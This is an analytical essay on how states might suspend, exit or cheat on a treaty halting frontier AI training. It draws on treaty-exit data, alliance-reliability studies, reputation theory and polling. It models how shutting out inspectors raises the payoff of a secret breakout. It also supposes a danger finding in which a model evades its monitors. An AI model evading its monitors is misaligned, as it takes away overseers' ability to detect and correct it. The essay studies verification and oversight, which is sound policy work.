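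### Why a government might prefer suspension

Suspension can be faster than withdrawal. In 2023, Putin signed the law suspending New START a week after announcing the suspension in a speech, whereas withdrawal would have required three months' notice. Russia's 2007 suspension was slower, with 150 days' warning. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement limiting AI. A state that could suspend the agreement instead would not have to give that notice.

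A government can also present a suspension as temporary. Russia told its partners in 2007 that it could resume the CFE Treaty "within a fairly short time frame" by presidential decision. It never did, and it never resumed New START either. In both cases it set a long list of conditions that the other parties were unlikely to accept. Two cases prove little, but a government should ask what would make the other side want to resume before it treats a suspension as a pause.

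It is less clear whether suspension does a government less political harm than withdrawal. The allies' patience between 2007 and 2011 suggests that it does, and a leader who suspends can tell voters and allies that the country is still in the treaty. However, Russia reacted mildly when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, so withdrawal can also do little political harm. The harm to Russia from suspending New START in 2023 is impossible to judge because the country was already under heavy sanctions for its war.

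Inspection is the easiest duty to drop. A government can turn inspectors away without moving a weapon or spending money, and it can truthfully say that it has exceeded no limit. It also benefits immediately, because other governments can no longer check what it does. Russia kept promising to observe New START's limits for three years after it ended the means of checking them. Iran has likewise kept inspectors out of its bombed sites while remaining in the NPT.

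Governments can also use suspension to bargain over other matters. Russia used its suspension of New START to press for an end to American support for Ukraine. China suspended nuclear stability talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Suspending an AI halt between the United States and China would give either government even more leverage. Beijing could suspend inspections in a dispute over Taiwan without intending to resume training, but Washington could not be sure of that.

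### Shutting out inspectors during a halt

Suppose Orvia announces in October that it is observing the halt in full but will admit no more inspectors, because it believes they are passing the layout of its data centres to Tamrin's hackers. The complaint may be true. Orvia's data centres are still running, but they would be running even if they were only serving customers.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what the closure is worth to a state that means to cheat. If Orvia keeps inspectors out for the first four months of a twelve-month response window, and they can't reconstruct afterwards what they missed, their chance of catching a breakout in time falls from 32%, which is just enough to deter one, to 23%. A breakout is then worth about 2.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for complying. If Orvia keeps them out for all twelve months, the chance is zero and a breakout is worth 3.2.

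These figures assume that Tamrin does nothing about the closure, as NATO did not respond in kind for almost four years. NATO could wait because Russia was not about to overrun Europe with the extra tanks, but Tamrin could not, because its window would be a year or less. If Tamrin treated the closure as proof of a breakout and restarted its own training, Orvia would gain nothing by cheating. But if Orvia were not cheating, Tamrin's response would end a halt that both were keeping.

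A treaty could lower that risk by setting a short period, perhaps a few weeks, in which the parties must settle a dispute over access before the other side may resume training. The Vienna Convention allows this, since Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach. The period would have to be much shorter than the three months in Article 65. Separating the duties would also help, so that a party suspending one kind of inspection still had to leave cameras and recording devices running. Inspectors who returned after three weeks could then check what the machines had been doing. Without those records, they would face the same problem the IAEA did at Yongbyon in 1994.

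## How often states leave treaties or break promises that fall due

North Korea, Russia and Ukraine are well known for trying to get out of security treaties, but most states in most years do not try to leave one. Several scholars have counted how often states leave treaties, and others have counted how often allies break their promises in war. The two sets of figures differ so much that a government would judge a halt's prospects quite differently depending on which set it used.

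### Exits from treaties

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer built the first large database of treaty exits. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), he counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. He also divided the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications registered by the end of it. In ten of the twelve periods the result was between 0.5% and 1.3%, or roughly one to three exits a year for every thousand ratifications. The rate is low, but there are so many treaties that from 1975 some state left one every ten days on average.

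The exits cluster in a few agreements. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any members. Among the 265 treaties from the first five years after the war, 37 had lost a member, a much larger share than among later treaties. Helfer suggests that governments may use exit to get rid of outdated agreements. That would probably not explain a state leaving a halt at activation, when the treaty had just begun to matter.

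Helfer's count leaves out treaties without an exit clause and notices that a government took back before they took effect, so it misses states that gave notice in order to bargain and then stayed. It also leaves out treaties between two states, where he says exits are much more common. A halt between Orvia and Tamrin alone would be such a treaty. His database also doesn't cover states that stayed in a treaty and cheated.

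A narrower count gives a much lower rate. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties. That is one exit for every 130 ratifications, compared with one for every 21 in Helfer's data. Schmidt used a different set of treaties and excluded withdrawals that states had coordinated, such as the end of the Warsaw Pact. Of the 572 exits, only 222 were the first from their treaty, and the other 350 followed at least one earlier exit.

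Most treaties allow states to leave. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, and about 70% of them have withdrawal provisions. The notice periods in more than half of her sample differ from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months (Huysmans and Crombez 2016, *Exit Clauses*). The 86 notice periods in Finke's comparison come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010). According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a long notice period is supposed to make a state more willing to join, because it knows it can get out, and to leave it with less to fear from another state's sudden opportunistic exit.

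### Exits from international organisations

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, summarise the largest study of states leaving organisations. They searched news archives for exits by 198 states from 534 organisations and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year. The number hasn't risen in recent years, although there are now many more organisations to leave.

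States whose policies have moved away from those of the other members are more likely to withdraw. So are states that are losing power, because they expect their bargaining position to get worse and would rather force a decision now, while rising states can wait. In a halt, the state that believed it was losing power would probably be the leader, because in Gan's model the follower could close the gap faster with every month of compliance.

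Populism, nationalism and the strength of an organisation's enforcement do not consistently predict withdrawal. The result for enforcement is mildly encouraging for strict inspections in a halt. But governments that dislike strict organisations may never have joined them, in which case the result is weak evidence that strict inspections would not drive states out.

The evidence on whether exits spread is mixed. Schmidt cites the two researchers' 2019 article as finding that one exit makes others more likely. In their newer brief, they report that most withdrawals are one-offs, except when a powerful member leaves first. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states followed within five years. This exception matters more for an AI halt, since any state whose departure could wreck the halt is powerful.

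Threats to leave are much more common than exits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, governments don't carry out about 90% of their threats. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Tverskoi counts more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. That looks like a higher rate of follow-through, but some of those exits may have come without a threat. Tamrin would have some reason to treat an Orvian notice as a bargaining tactic, but it would still have to decide within a few months whether Orvia would actually leave.

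About half of the states that withdraw return. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, came back in 1962, left again in 1970 and came back in 1977. Helfer describes governments that quit organisations with no exit clause, such as Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and rejoined within a few years. They accepted the organisation's polite description of their absence as a pause in participation. A member's return after three years is mostly a success for a whaling commission, but a state that left an AI halt for that long would return with three years of AI training done.

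The data stop in 2022, before the latest wave of American exits. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. If all 66 counted, that would equal about nineteen years of withdrawals by all the world's governments at the normal rate. But Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out in a United Nations University brief that only a handful are formal organisations with member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The university itself is on the list and has no member states. The United States is keeping its seats at the World Bank and in the Security Council, where it has the most influence. It has left the World Health Organization, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have left the West African bloc that suspended them after military coups. The total number of withdrawals may not have changed much, but the United States, which any serious halt would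 have to include, is now among the states that leave most often.

### Why the raw rate misleads

A government that wanted reassurance could point to the NPT. Its members, now about 190, have together spent roughly 9,000 to 10,000 years in the treaty since 1970, and one has claimed to leave. That is a rate of about 0.01% per member per year, though none of these studies calculates it.

Most of those members never wanted a nuclear weapon, though, or could not have built one, so their good behaviour is not evidence of how a member behaves when it does want one. Suppose that only ten members ever seriously wanted a bomb, for ten years each. (The numbers are invented, but a list of such states would be short.) One exit in their 100 member-years is a rate of 1% a year, around a hundred times the raw rate, and means that one in ten left over the decade. States can also renege without leaving. The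 IAEA's board has found Iran in breach while it remains a member, so on these invented numbers at least two of the ten failed to keep the treaty.

The raw rate at which states leave treaties or break promises would be even less useful for judging a halt. A hundred small countries could sign and keep every promise without affecting frontier training, because none of them does any. The members that matter are those with leading laboratories, and their obligations would take effect just when they had the most to gain by breaking them.

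### Treaties that ask for little

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states might mostly comply with treaties because most treaties ask little of them. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply even though other governments rarely punish violations, and had concluded that punishment wasn't very important. Downs and his colleagues called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more severe the punishment needed to stop it. If governments also avoid deals they expect to be unenforceable, as Fearon argued, the record of existing treaties can't show what would happen to a demanding one.

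Suppose governments make a hundred promises. Ninety require nothing they weren't already doing, and they keep all ninety. The other ten are hard to keep, and they break four. Overall compliance is 96%, but a government about to rely on one of the hard promises should expect only a 60% chance that it will be kept.

The argument doesn't show that states break demanding treaties. The parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe destroyed tens of thousands of heavy weapons, which was a real sacrifice even if the end of the Cold War had made many of them surplus. But the argument does mean that a high average rate of compliance is weak evidence that states will keep any particular demanding treaty. A conditional halt is unusual because it would require little at signature and a great deal at activation. If Orvia admitted inspectors and filed its compute reports for ten years, that would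 show it was willing to do those things, but not that it would halt.

Strict exit terms could keep out some governments that would sign a halt only because it requires little of them at first. Helfer notes that a strict exit clause, or a ban on leaving, weeds out states that aren't serious about complying.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

A state may leave a treaty when a duty it has accepted becomes expensive, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set emissions targets for industrialised countries. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002. Its target for 2008 to 2012 was an average 6% below its 1990 emissions, but in 2009 it emitted about 17% more than in 1990. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said staying would cost about C$14 billion, because Canada would have to buy emissions credits from abroad, and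 he objected that the United States and China had no targets to meet.

Canada gave the year's notice that the Kyoto Protocol required, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year commitment period ended. It was therefore no longer a party when it would have had to account for missing its emissions target.

Canada's withdrawal is evidence against the idea that long notice prevents opportunistic exit. A year's notice was long enough to stop a sudden departure, but Canada could see years in advance that it would miss its target and when its obligation would fall due. Orvia had the same advantage, since its engineers foresaw the September result in March. A notice period prevents such exits only if it is longer than the warning a government gets that an obligation is about to take effect. An AI laboratory might foresee a failed test six months or two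 weeks ahead, and it would usually know before anyone abroad did.

Of the nearly forty states with Kyoto targets, only Canada withdrew. Russia and Ukraine could meet their targets without cutting emissions, which had already fallen sharply when Soviet industry collapsed. Japan and Spain were among the countries that would have missed their targets without buying credits, and both bought them and stayed. A fair comparison with a halt would therefore count only the few states under pressure, among which leaving was the exception but not unthinkable. Even that pressure was slight compared with the pressure of a halt, because Canada's government did not think the country's security depended on its emissions.

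### How often allies keep their promises

A military alliance is closer to a conditional halt than a climate treaty is. A state promises in peacetime to do something burdensome if a specified event occurs, and for years the promise may require very little. When a war starts, the ally has to decide whether to honour its promise in changed circumstances, with the burden now clear. Researchers have been counting these decisions since around 1980, and *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, reviews the results.

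| Study | Period | Which promises count | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Any alliance whose member went to war | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Any alliance whose member went to war | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | Promises to defend, attack or not attack, if the war fits the text | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same approach as Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 50% |
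| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Promises to defend an ally under attack | 41% |

The early studies asked only whether a state had joined its ally's war. Many alliances promise much less than that. Some oblige their members to consult each other, or to stay neutral, and a state that consulted and then stayed at home would have counted as unreliable. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) read the treaties instead. They asked what each member had promised and whether this particular war was one the promise covered. Storm gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, under which the United States had to respond only to communist aggression. When India attacked Pakistan, a fellow member, in 1971, that treaty did not require Washington to help. (A separate agreement of 1959 did commit it to Pakistan's defence.)

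Most of the jump from about a quarter to about three-quarters seems to come from this more careful reading. Even with decades to study the documents, researchers can differ by a factor of three on how often allies keep their promises, largely because they disagree on what was promised and when it fell due. Orvia and Tamrin would have the same disagreement in real time over the scores of twelve and nine.

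Berkemeier and Fuhrmann then updated the data and extended it to 2003. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) reports a compliance rate of 50%. The rate was much higher before the Second World War than after it, so allies must have kept well under half of their promises after 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the United States as having fulfilled none of its commitments since 1945, even though most of its alliances have lasted.

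Storm thinks the method partly explains these numbers. The studies count an alliance only when a war tests it, so they leave out alliances that worked so well that nobody attacked their members. Wars between states have also been fairly rare since 1945, so the sample is small as well as skewed. Attackers presumably prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, which would make the tested alliances less reliable than average. The studies also treat a promise as fulfilled only if the ally enters the war, so sending weapons or warships without fighting doesn't count.

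The most careful recent estimate is somewhat higher. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* finds that, over two hundred years, allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked and violated about one-third. It confirms that reliability fell after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes the fall in those alliances to a few closely related cases. A few wars can therefore change the modern rate substantially.

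Researchers disagree about which states break promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), which covers 1816 to 1944, finds more violations by major powers and non-democracies. It also finds that a promise is more likely to fail if a state's power or policymaking process has changed since it signed. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, attributes reliability to the strategic situation and opportunities to renege rather than to democracy. Neither account is reassuring about a halt, since the main parties would be major powers and the treaty would exist because of a rapid change in relative power.

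### The range for a halt

Apart from early studies that ignored what the treaties said, research has found that allies broke about 25% to 60% of the promises that wars made due. If the same rates apply to a halt, each major state has about a 25% to 60% chance of reneging once the trigger is met. Annual exit rates of a fraction of 1% shouldn't be used as the bottom of this range, because they measure how often states leave treaties in a given year, not how often they break promises that have fallen due.

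The analogy between wars and data centres is loose and could be wrong in either direction. A halt may be easier to keep than a promise to join a war, because a state that keeps it loses money and position rather than lives. A danger finding might frighten both governments, and each can reward the other's compliance by continuing to comply. An attacker can time a war to exploit an unreliable ally, but nobody times a halt's activation that way, although Orvia might delay a test. On the other hand, an ally cannot hide that it stayed out of a war, whereas a state in a halt can announce that it has stopped training and secretly continue.

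The risk that a halt breaks down also accumulates over time. Alliance figures measure whether a state kept its promise in a particular war, but states in a halt must decide repeatedly whether to comply. If a halt had only a 5% chance of breaking down in any three months, it would have about a 54% chance of lasting three years (0.95^12). A halt also needs more than one state to comply. If Orvia and Tamrin each had a one-in-three chance of reneging, and their choices were independent, the chance that both would comply would be only about 44%. In practice, each state's choice would depend partly on whether it expected the other to stay, which could make it more or less likely that both complied.

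The finding about changes since signature may be the most useful one for drafters. A treaty that lay dormant for five years would fall due in a different American presidential term, perhaps under a president who had campaigned against it. The balance of AI capability would also have shifted, possibly several times. Requiring governments to renew the treaty every year or two while it is dormant would show earlier whether a member had changed its mind, but it would also give that member regular chances to leave before the halt could bind it.

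## Whether reputation and public opinion would hold a state to the halt

The alliance studies measure how often states broke their promises, but not the consequences for those states. Even if nobody penalized a government for leaving a halt, other states might trust it less in later negotiations, and people at home might turn against the leader who had made the promise. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if no state can shut down another's AI hardware.

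### What a good name is worth

In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no particular respect for law. He argues that they still keep some costly promises, because other states will give more in exchange for a promise from a state they trust. When a state breaks a promise, others trust it less, but how much less depends on what they had expected.

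If Iceland and Lesotho signed a treaty not to invade each other, Guzman writes, neither would earn any credit for keeping it. And when everybody expects a state to break a promise because keeping it has become too burdensome, they learn nothing new from the breach and the state's reputation doesn't suffer. Between these extremes, others expect a state with a good reputation to comply up to a certain burden, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller one. A state loses standing by breaking a promise that others expected it to keep, and gains standing by keeping one that they expected it to break.

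Years of compliance with a dormant halt would likewise earn Orvia very little credit. Once the halt binds, the temptation may be so obvious that other governments expect Orvia to leave and think no worse of it for doing so. Guzman accepts that other pressures outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade. His model also assumes that governments know what a state would gain by defecting. In a halt they would be guessing, and Orvia's reputation would suffer most if they had underestimated how much it wanted to train.

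A simple condition shows how strong the restraint is. A state stays in the halt if

g ≤ r × d ÷ (1 − d)

Here g is the state's one-off gain from leaving, r is the value of the standing it loses in each later year, and d is the weight its government gives to next year compared with this one. If r is 1 and d is 0.9, the lost standing is worth 9 to the government today, so the state leaves only if it gains more than 9.

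A government that expects a decisive lead in AI may think that it will soon no longer need anyone's trust. If it sees a 50% chance each year that its past standing will permanently stop mattering, the effective weight on the next year falls to 0.45 and the restraint falls to about 0.8. If it instead sees a single 50% chance, resolved as soon as it leaves the halt, the restraint is 4.5. A government would probably not know which case it was in.

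Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, adds that governments make these decisions, and governments don't last as long as states. A government with two years left in office may ignore most of the harm its successors will suffer. A leader who counts only the next four years would value the same loss at 3.1.

| What the government expects or counts | Restraint if r = 1 | Yearly loss of standing needed to offset a gain of 0.7 |
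|---|---|---|
| Standing matters indefinitely | 9.0 | 0.08 |
| A single even chance that standing stops mattering at once | 4.5 | 0.16 |
| Only the next four years count | 3.1 | 0.23 |
| An even chance every year that standing stops mattering | 0.8 | 0.86 |

The last column uses Gan's baseline, in which an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5, a gain of 0.7. In the bottom row, reputation would hold the state back only if reneging lost it about a third of the value of complying every year. It is hard to see how ordinary diplomatic distrust could do that much damage. In the top row, a yearly loss of 0.08 is enough, which seems quite possible for a country with many allies and trade partners.

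These rows could all describe the same country at different times. Brewster suggests that an American president may care more about the country's standing in the first year of a term than in a re-election year. A dictator with secure support may plan decades ahead, while one facing a revolt may not plan past the month. Whether reputation restrained Orvia in October would therefore depend partly on the timing of its domestic politics, which is unrelated to AI.

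### Which promises lose credit

Guzman's critics doubt that r is large. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations. They compare the state to a neighbour's teenager whom you have known for years. If he builds you a bad website, you won't let him teach your daughter programming, but you will still pay him to look after your house.

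On their account, a breach lowers trust only in agreements that the same kinds of shock would make more burdensome to keep and that the defecting state values no more than the one it broke. They note that the literature contains virtually no examples of a state losing trust in trade and security because it broke, for example, an environmental agreement.

Under the first condition, leaving a halt would mostly damage a state's reputation in other agreements on AI, chips and perhaps cyber weapons, so Orvia's creditors and fishing partners would have little reason to worry. The second condition works against a state that leaves. If Orvia's president had called the halt essential to human survival and then left it, other governments could conclude that Orvia would abandon any lesser AI agreement too. A government that praises the treaty loudly at signature therefore risks more of its reputation,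 and one that signs quietly may be trying to keep the option to leave.

Guzman replies that separate reputations can make the restraint stronger in some fields. If only trade decisions affect a state's trade reputation, each one affects it more. The United States might then protect its trade reputation carefully and neglect its environmental one. Whether separate reputations would strengthen or weaken the restraint on AI depends on whether governments expect to want further AI agreements after the halt. A state that hoped to win the race outright would not expect to want them.

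Downs and Jones make an exception for newly established states and new regimes, which have no record yet. These try harder to look reliable, because prospective partners are likely to test them on modest agreements before trusting them with important ones. Few states are in this position, and neither the United States nor China is among them. But neither has much of a record on AI agreements, so the exchange of testing methods they have discussed could serve as a similar test. However, Downs and Jones also describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel, in which a player keeps its word while little is at stake so that it can exploit the trust later, when the stakes are high. A long dormant period would give a patient state that opportunity, and Tamrin couldn't tell from Orvia's behaviour in those years whether it was reliable or just waiting.

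Brewster raises a further problem with treaties that need wide membership. Reputation is supposed to deter breaches because other states exclude an unreliable state from later deals, but excluding a large polluter from the next climate treaty would hurt the climate more than the original breach did. No later AI treaty would be worth much without Orvia, so the others would invite it back. They might demand more intrusive inspections the second time, but that would be a much milder penalty than exclusion.

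Reputation also restrains some ways of leaving more than others. Guzman's theory concerns a state's record of obeying international law, and a state that gives proper notice under a withdrawal clause has obeyed it. Brewster separates this record from a state's wider image as a good global citizen. The Bush administration may have harmed that image by leaving the ABM Treaty, but it broke no legal promise. A secret breach does not harm a state's reputation until someone discovers it. If a state denies that the trigger was met, other governments are left unsure whether it committed a breach. So reputation would most strongly deter an open violation, which a government looking for a way out is least likely to choose.

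### Whether leaders judge each other by the past

Some political scientists think governments pay little attention to each other's records. The most influential studies concern *resolve*, a state's willingness to risk war for its aims. Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), concludes that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. He argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to the circumstances, so they don't expect it to back down next time, but they attribute unwelcome behaviour, such as standing firm, to the adversary's character.

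If Mercer's psychology carries over to a halt, Tamrin would welcome Orvia's compliance but attribute it to circumstances, such as fear of the new model or pressure from allies. It would resent Orvia's departure and attribute it to Orvia's character. Orvia could then lose standing with Tamrin by leaving but gain almost none by staying, which still gives it some reason to stay.

*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) examines how German leaders judged British and French threats during the crises of the 1930s. The leaders believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. Whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments made little difference. By this account, Tamrin would judge Orvia's next promise by Orvia's chips and what Orvia stood to gain, and would give little weight to what Orvia did last time.

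Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think that Press looked for the effects of reputation too late. Past conduct shapes what leaders believe about a rival's interests, and by the time a crisis starts they take that belief for granted and no longer mention its source. In 1982 the Argentine government was confident that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands. Its foreign minister believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had preferred making deals to using force, most recently over Rhodesia. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistical tests, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new disputes, even after a change of leader. That is evidence against the idea that a new government is free of its predecessor's reputation, although the evidence was weaker across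 different kinds of dispute.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo seem to make the stronger case on whether reputations exist, but their findings concern resolve, and quitting a halt may make a state look more resolute. Evidence on reliability is more relevant. In War on the Rocks, they cite research showing that countries that honour their alliances are more sought after as partners and get better terms. A government that cared more about looking tough than looking reliable could still think that leaving would help its reputation.

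Concern for reputation may also restrain leaders who overestimate how closely their adversaries watch them. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes Press as writing that leaders ignore an adversary's past conduct but assume that the adversary is watching theirs. If he is right, a president might stay in a halt to protect a reputation that nobody abroad was tracking. Drafters can't rely on that belief, and a president's advisers might talk him out of it.

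Reneging may also harm a state in ways that have little to do with future treaties. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the Washington University Global Studies Law Review, argues that breaking a security commitment can mark a state as a threat because it signals a lack of restraint. A decisive lead in AI would not end other governments' fear of the state and could make it worse, since they would respond to what the state might do with its lead.

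### What experiments say about punishment at home

The theory of audience costs comes from a 1994 article by Fearon. In his model, two governments in a public crisis can back down, attack or escalate, and the domestic political penalty for backing down grows as the crisis goes on. A leader who would face a large penalty is less likely to retreat, so the other side takes the threat more seriously. Fearon thought that democracies could use this better than other states, because voters can remove a leader. By the same reasoning, a president who publicly promised to stop training would face a penalty at home for resuming, and Beijing could draw some confidence from that.

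Michael Tomz tested the idea in 2007 in survey experiments on American adults. He told them about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said from the start that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader won in both. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. It was stronger when the president had gone further before retreating, for example by sending troops, and among politically active people. Many respondents said they worried about the country's reputation, so punishment at home may depend on voters believing that reputation matters, though Press thinks foreign leaders mostly ignore it.

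Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) thought that this design mixed up disapproval of making a threat with disapproval of backing down from it. They added a version in which the president made the threat and carried it out. Comparing it with the version in which he stayed out shows how many people object to the threat itself. They concluded that the usual experiments overstate how much people care about consistency. Polls about a halt would have the same problem. Some voters would disapprove of a president who signed the treaty and then left it, but they would be objecting to his signing and would be pleased that he had left.

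An experiment on trade by Stephen Chaudoin (2014) is closer to the case of leaving a treaty. He asked Americans to judge a president's decision on trade restrictions, and told some of them that restrictions would break an international agreement. Breaking the agreement mattered mainly to people without firm views on trade, while the others mostly judged the policy itself. If voters treat AI the same way, those who want a halt will punish a leader for leaving it, and those who want a race will reward him. The treaty would add to the punishment mainly among people without firm views, who often pay the least attention.

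The experiments tell respondents exactly what the president promised, but real leaders rarely speak so plainly. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) argued from cases that leaders prefer vague threats that leave them room to retreat, and that voters care more about the outcome than about whether leaders did what they said. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. A halt treaty would differ from a vague threat because it has a text and a date. Its weak point is the trigger, because a leader who says the September test was faulty hasn't visibly gone back on anything, and most voters can't judge a score of nine against a score of twelve.

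### The excuse of new information

A 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz bears most directly on a halt. They also described a president who threatened to send troops against an invader and then backed down, but in some versions he explained that new information had convinced him that sending troops would not serve the country's interests. Respondents punished him much less when he gave that reason, and his party made little difference. Voters apparently distinguish between a leader who breaks his word and one who changes his mind for a good reason. That distinction is sensible, but a dishonest leader could exploit it by claiming to have new information.

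A finding activates the halt, so any government leaving it would have new information since signing. Orvia's president could say that his scientists now understand the model far better than when he signed, that intelligence shows Tamrin has a secret programme, or that a third country is about to overtake both. He might be right, but voters could not check the strongest of these claims because they would rest on secret intelligence.

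New information may work less well as an excuse in a halt than it did in the experiment. In Levendusky and Horowitz's scenario, the information was a reason to do less than the president had promised, by keeping soldiers at home. In a halt, the most prominent new information would be the finding of danger that triggered it, which is a reason to keep the promise. A president who leaves the halt has to persuade people that some other discovery outweighs the finding that a model evades its monitors, which will be harder if they have already seen the evidence.

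The treaty could require both governments to publish the test results and a plain explanation on the day the halt takes effect, leaving out only details that would help someone copy the model. A leader who withdrew a month later would then be contradicting his own government's statement. The experiment doesn't show how much this would help, because its respondents heard no competing account of the information.

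### What American polls can and can't show

Most Americans want slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought it was too fast. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) had already reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow development and 8% wanted to speed it up, in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution.

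The polls differ on Republicans, whose opinion matters most to a Republican president. YouGov found that 66% of them thought AI was advancing too quickly, while AP-NORC found only about half. The results for Democrats were close, at 71% and about three-quarters. A president would have less to fear from leaving a halt if the anger came mainly from voters who already opposed him.

None of these polls asked about a treaty, and none asked what voters would think of a president who left one. Some come nearer by setting safety against competition with China:

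- About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.
- Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to race for a decisive advantage, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

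The wording probably widened the margins. The 2024 survey also included a question about a "careful controlled approach", described as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. But the margins are too wide to come from wording alone, and they suggest that it would be unpopular for a president to abandon a working halt just to get ahead.

A president who wanted to leave the halt could claim that China was cheating and pulling ahead, and voters would already be inclined to believe him. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, against 22% who thought it not too important or not at all important. Americans were also three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. Many voters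 who care most about human control might agree with him too, because a halt that only one side observes doesn't keep AI under control. Voters would then punish a leader for leaving a halt they think is working, and possibly for staying in one they think has failed.

Public disapproval does not necessarily change AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, yet he went on opposing any brake on its development. Voters who disagree with him also lack an obvious alternative. About 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Audience costs depend on a rival politician who benefits from the leader's broken promise. If the opposition took up the halt as a cause, leaving it could do the leader much more political damage.

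Elites might supply some of the pressure. The same report notes that even leaders of companies developing frontier models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If they publicly called the president's new information false, they would damage his excuse more than any poll would. But their companies would be losing money on idle data centres, and executives who called for a slowdown before activation may no longer support one a year into a halt.

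### Governments without competitive elections

China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders may still be punished for backing down. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many authoritarian governments can generate audience costs because members of the ruling elite can remove the leader. The exceptions include rulers who have so much personal control over careers and the security services that trying to remove them is too dangerous. China probably fitted her argument better before Xi Jinping concentrated power in himself. If he decided to leave a halt, the people best placed to punish him would be officials who owe him their positions.

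Public opinion also puts some pressure on governments to keep their word. Jessica Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans had in Tomz's study. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) found that Chinese respondents accepted a retreat more readily when the government justified it, for example by citing economic development or mediation by the United Nations. They were less forgiving when the government retreated under American military threats.

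That last result creates a problem for Washington in a halt. If it publicly threatened Beijing to keep it from leaving, staying in could look like submission, and complying might hurt the Chinese government more at home than leaving would. Private threats would avoid this but would do less to reassure American voters.

There is little data on what the Chinese public thinks about AI. Axios cites a KPMG study from early 2023 in which 86% of respondents in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States. The question was about regulation in general, and people in China may answer such questions cautiously. If the confidence is real, it would make leaving the halt easier for Beijing, because citizens would tend to accept the official reason. It would also make the halt easier to announce and defend. The government would face no opposition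 party in either case, and it controls most of what its citizens hear about the test results.

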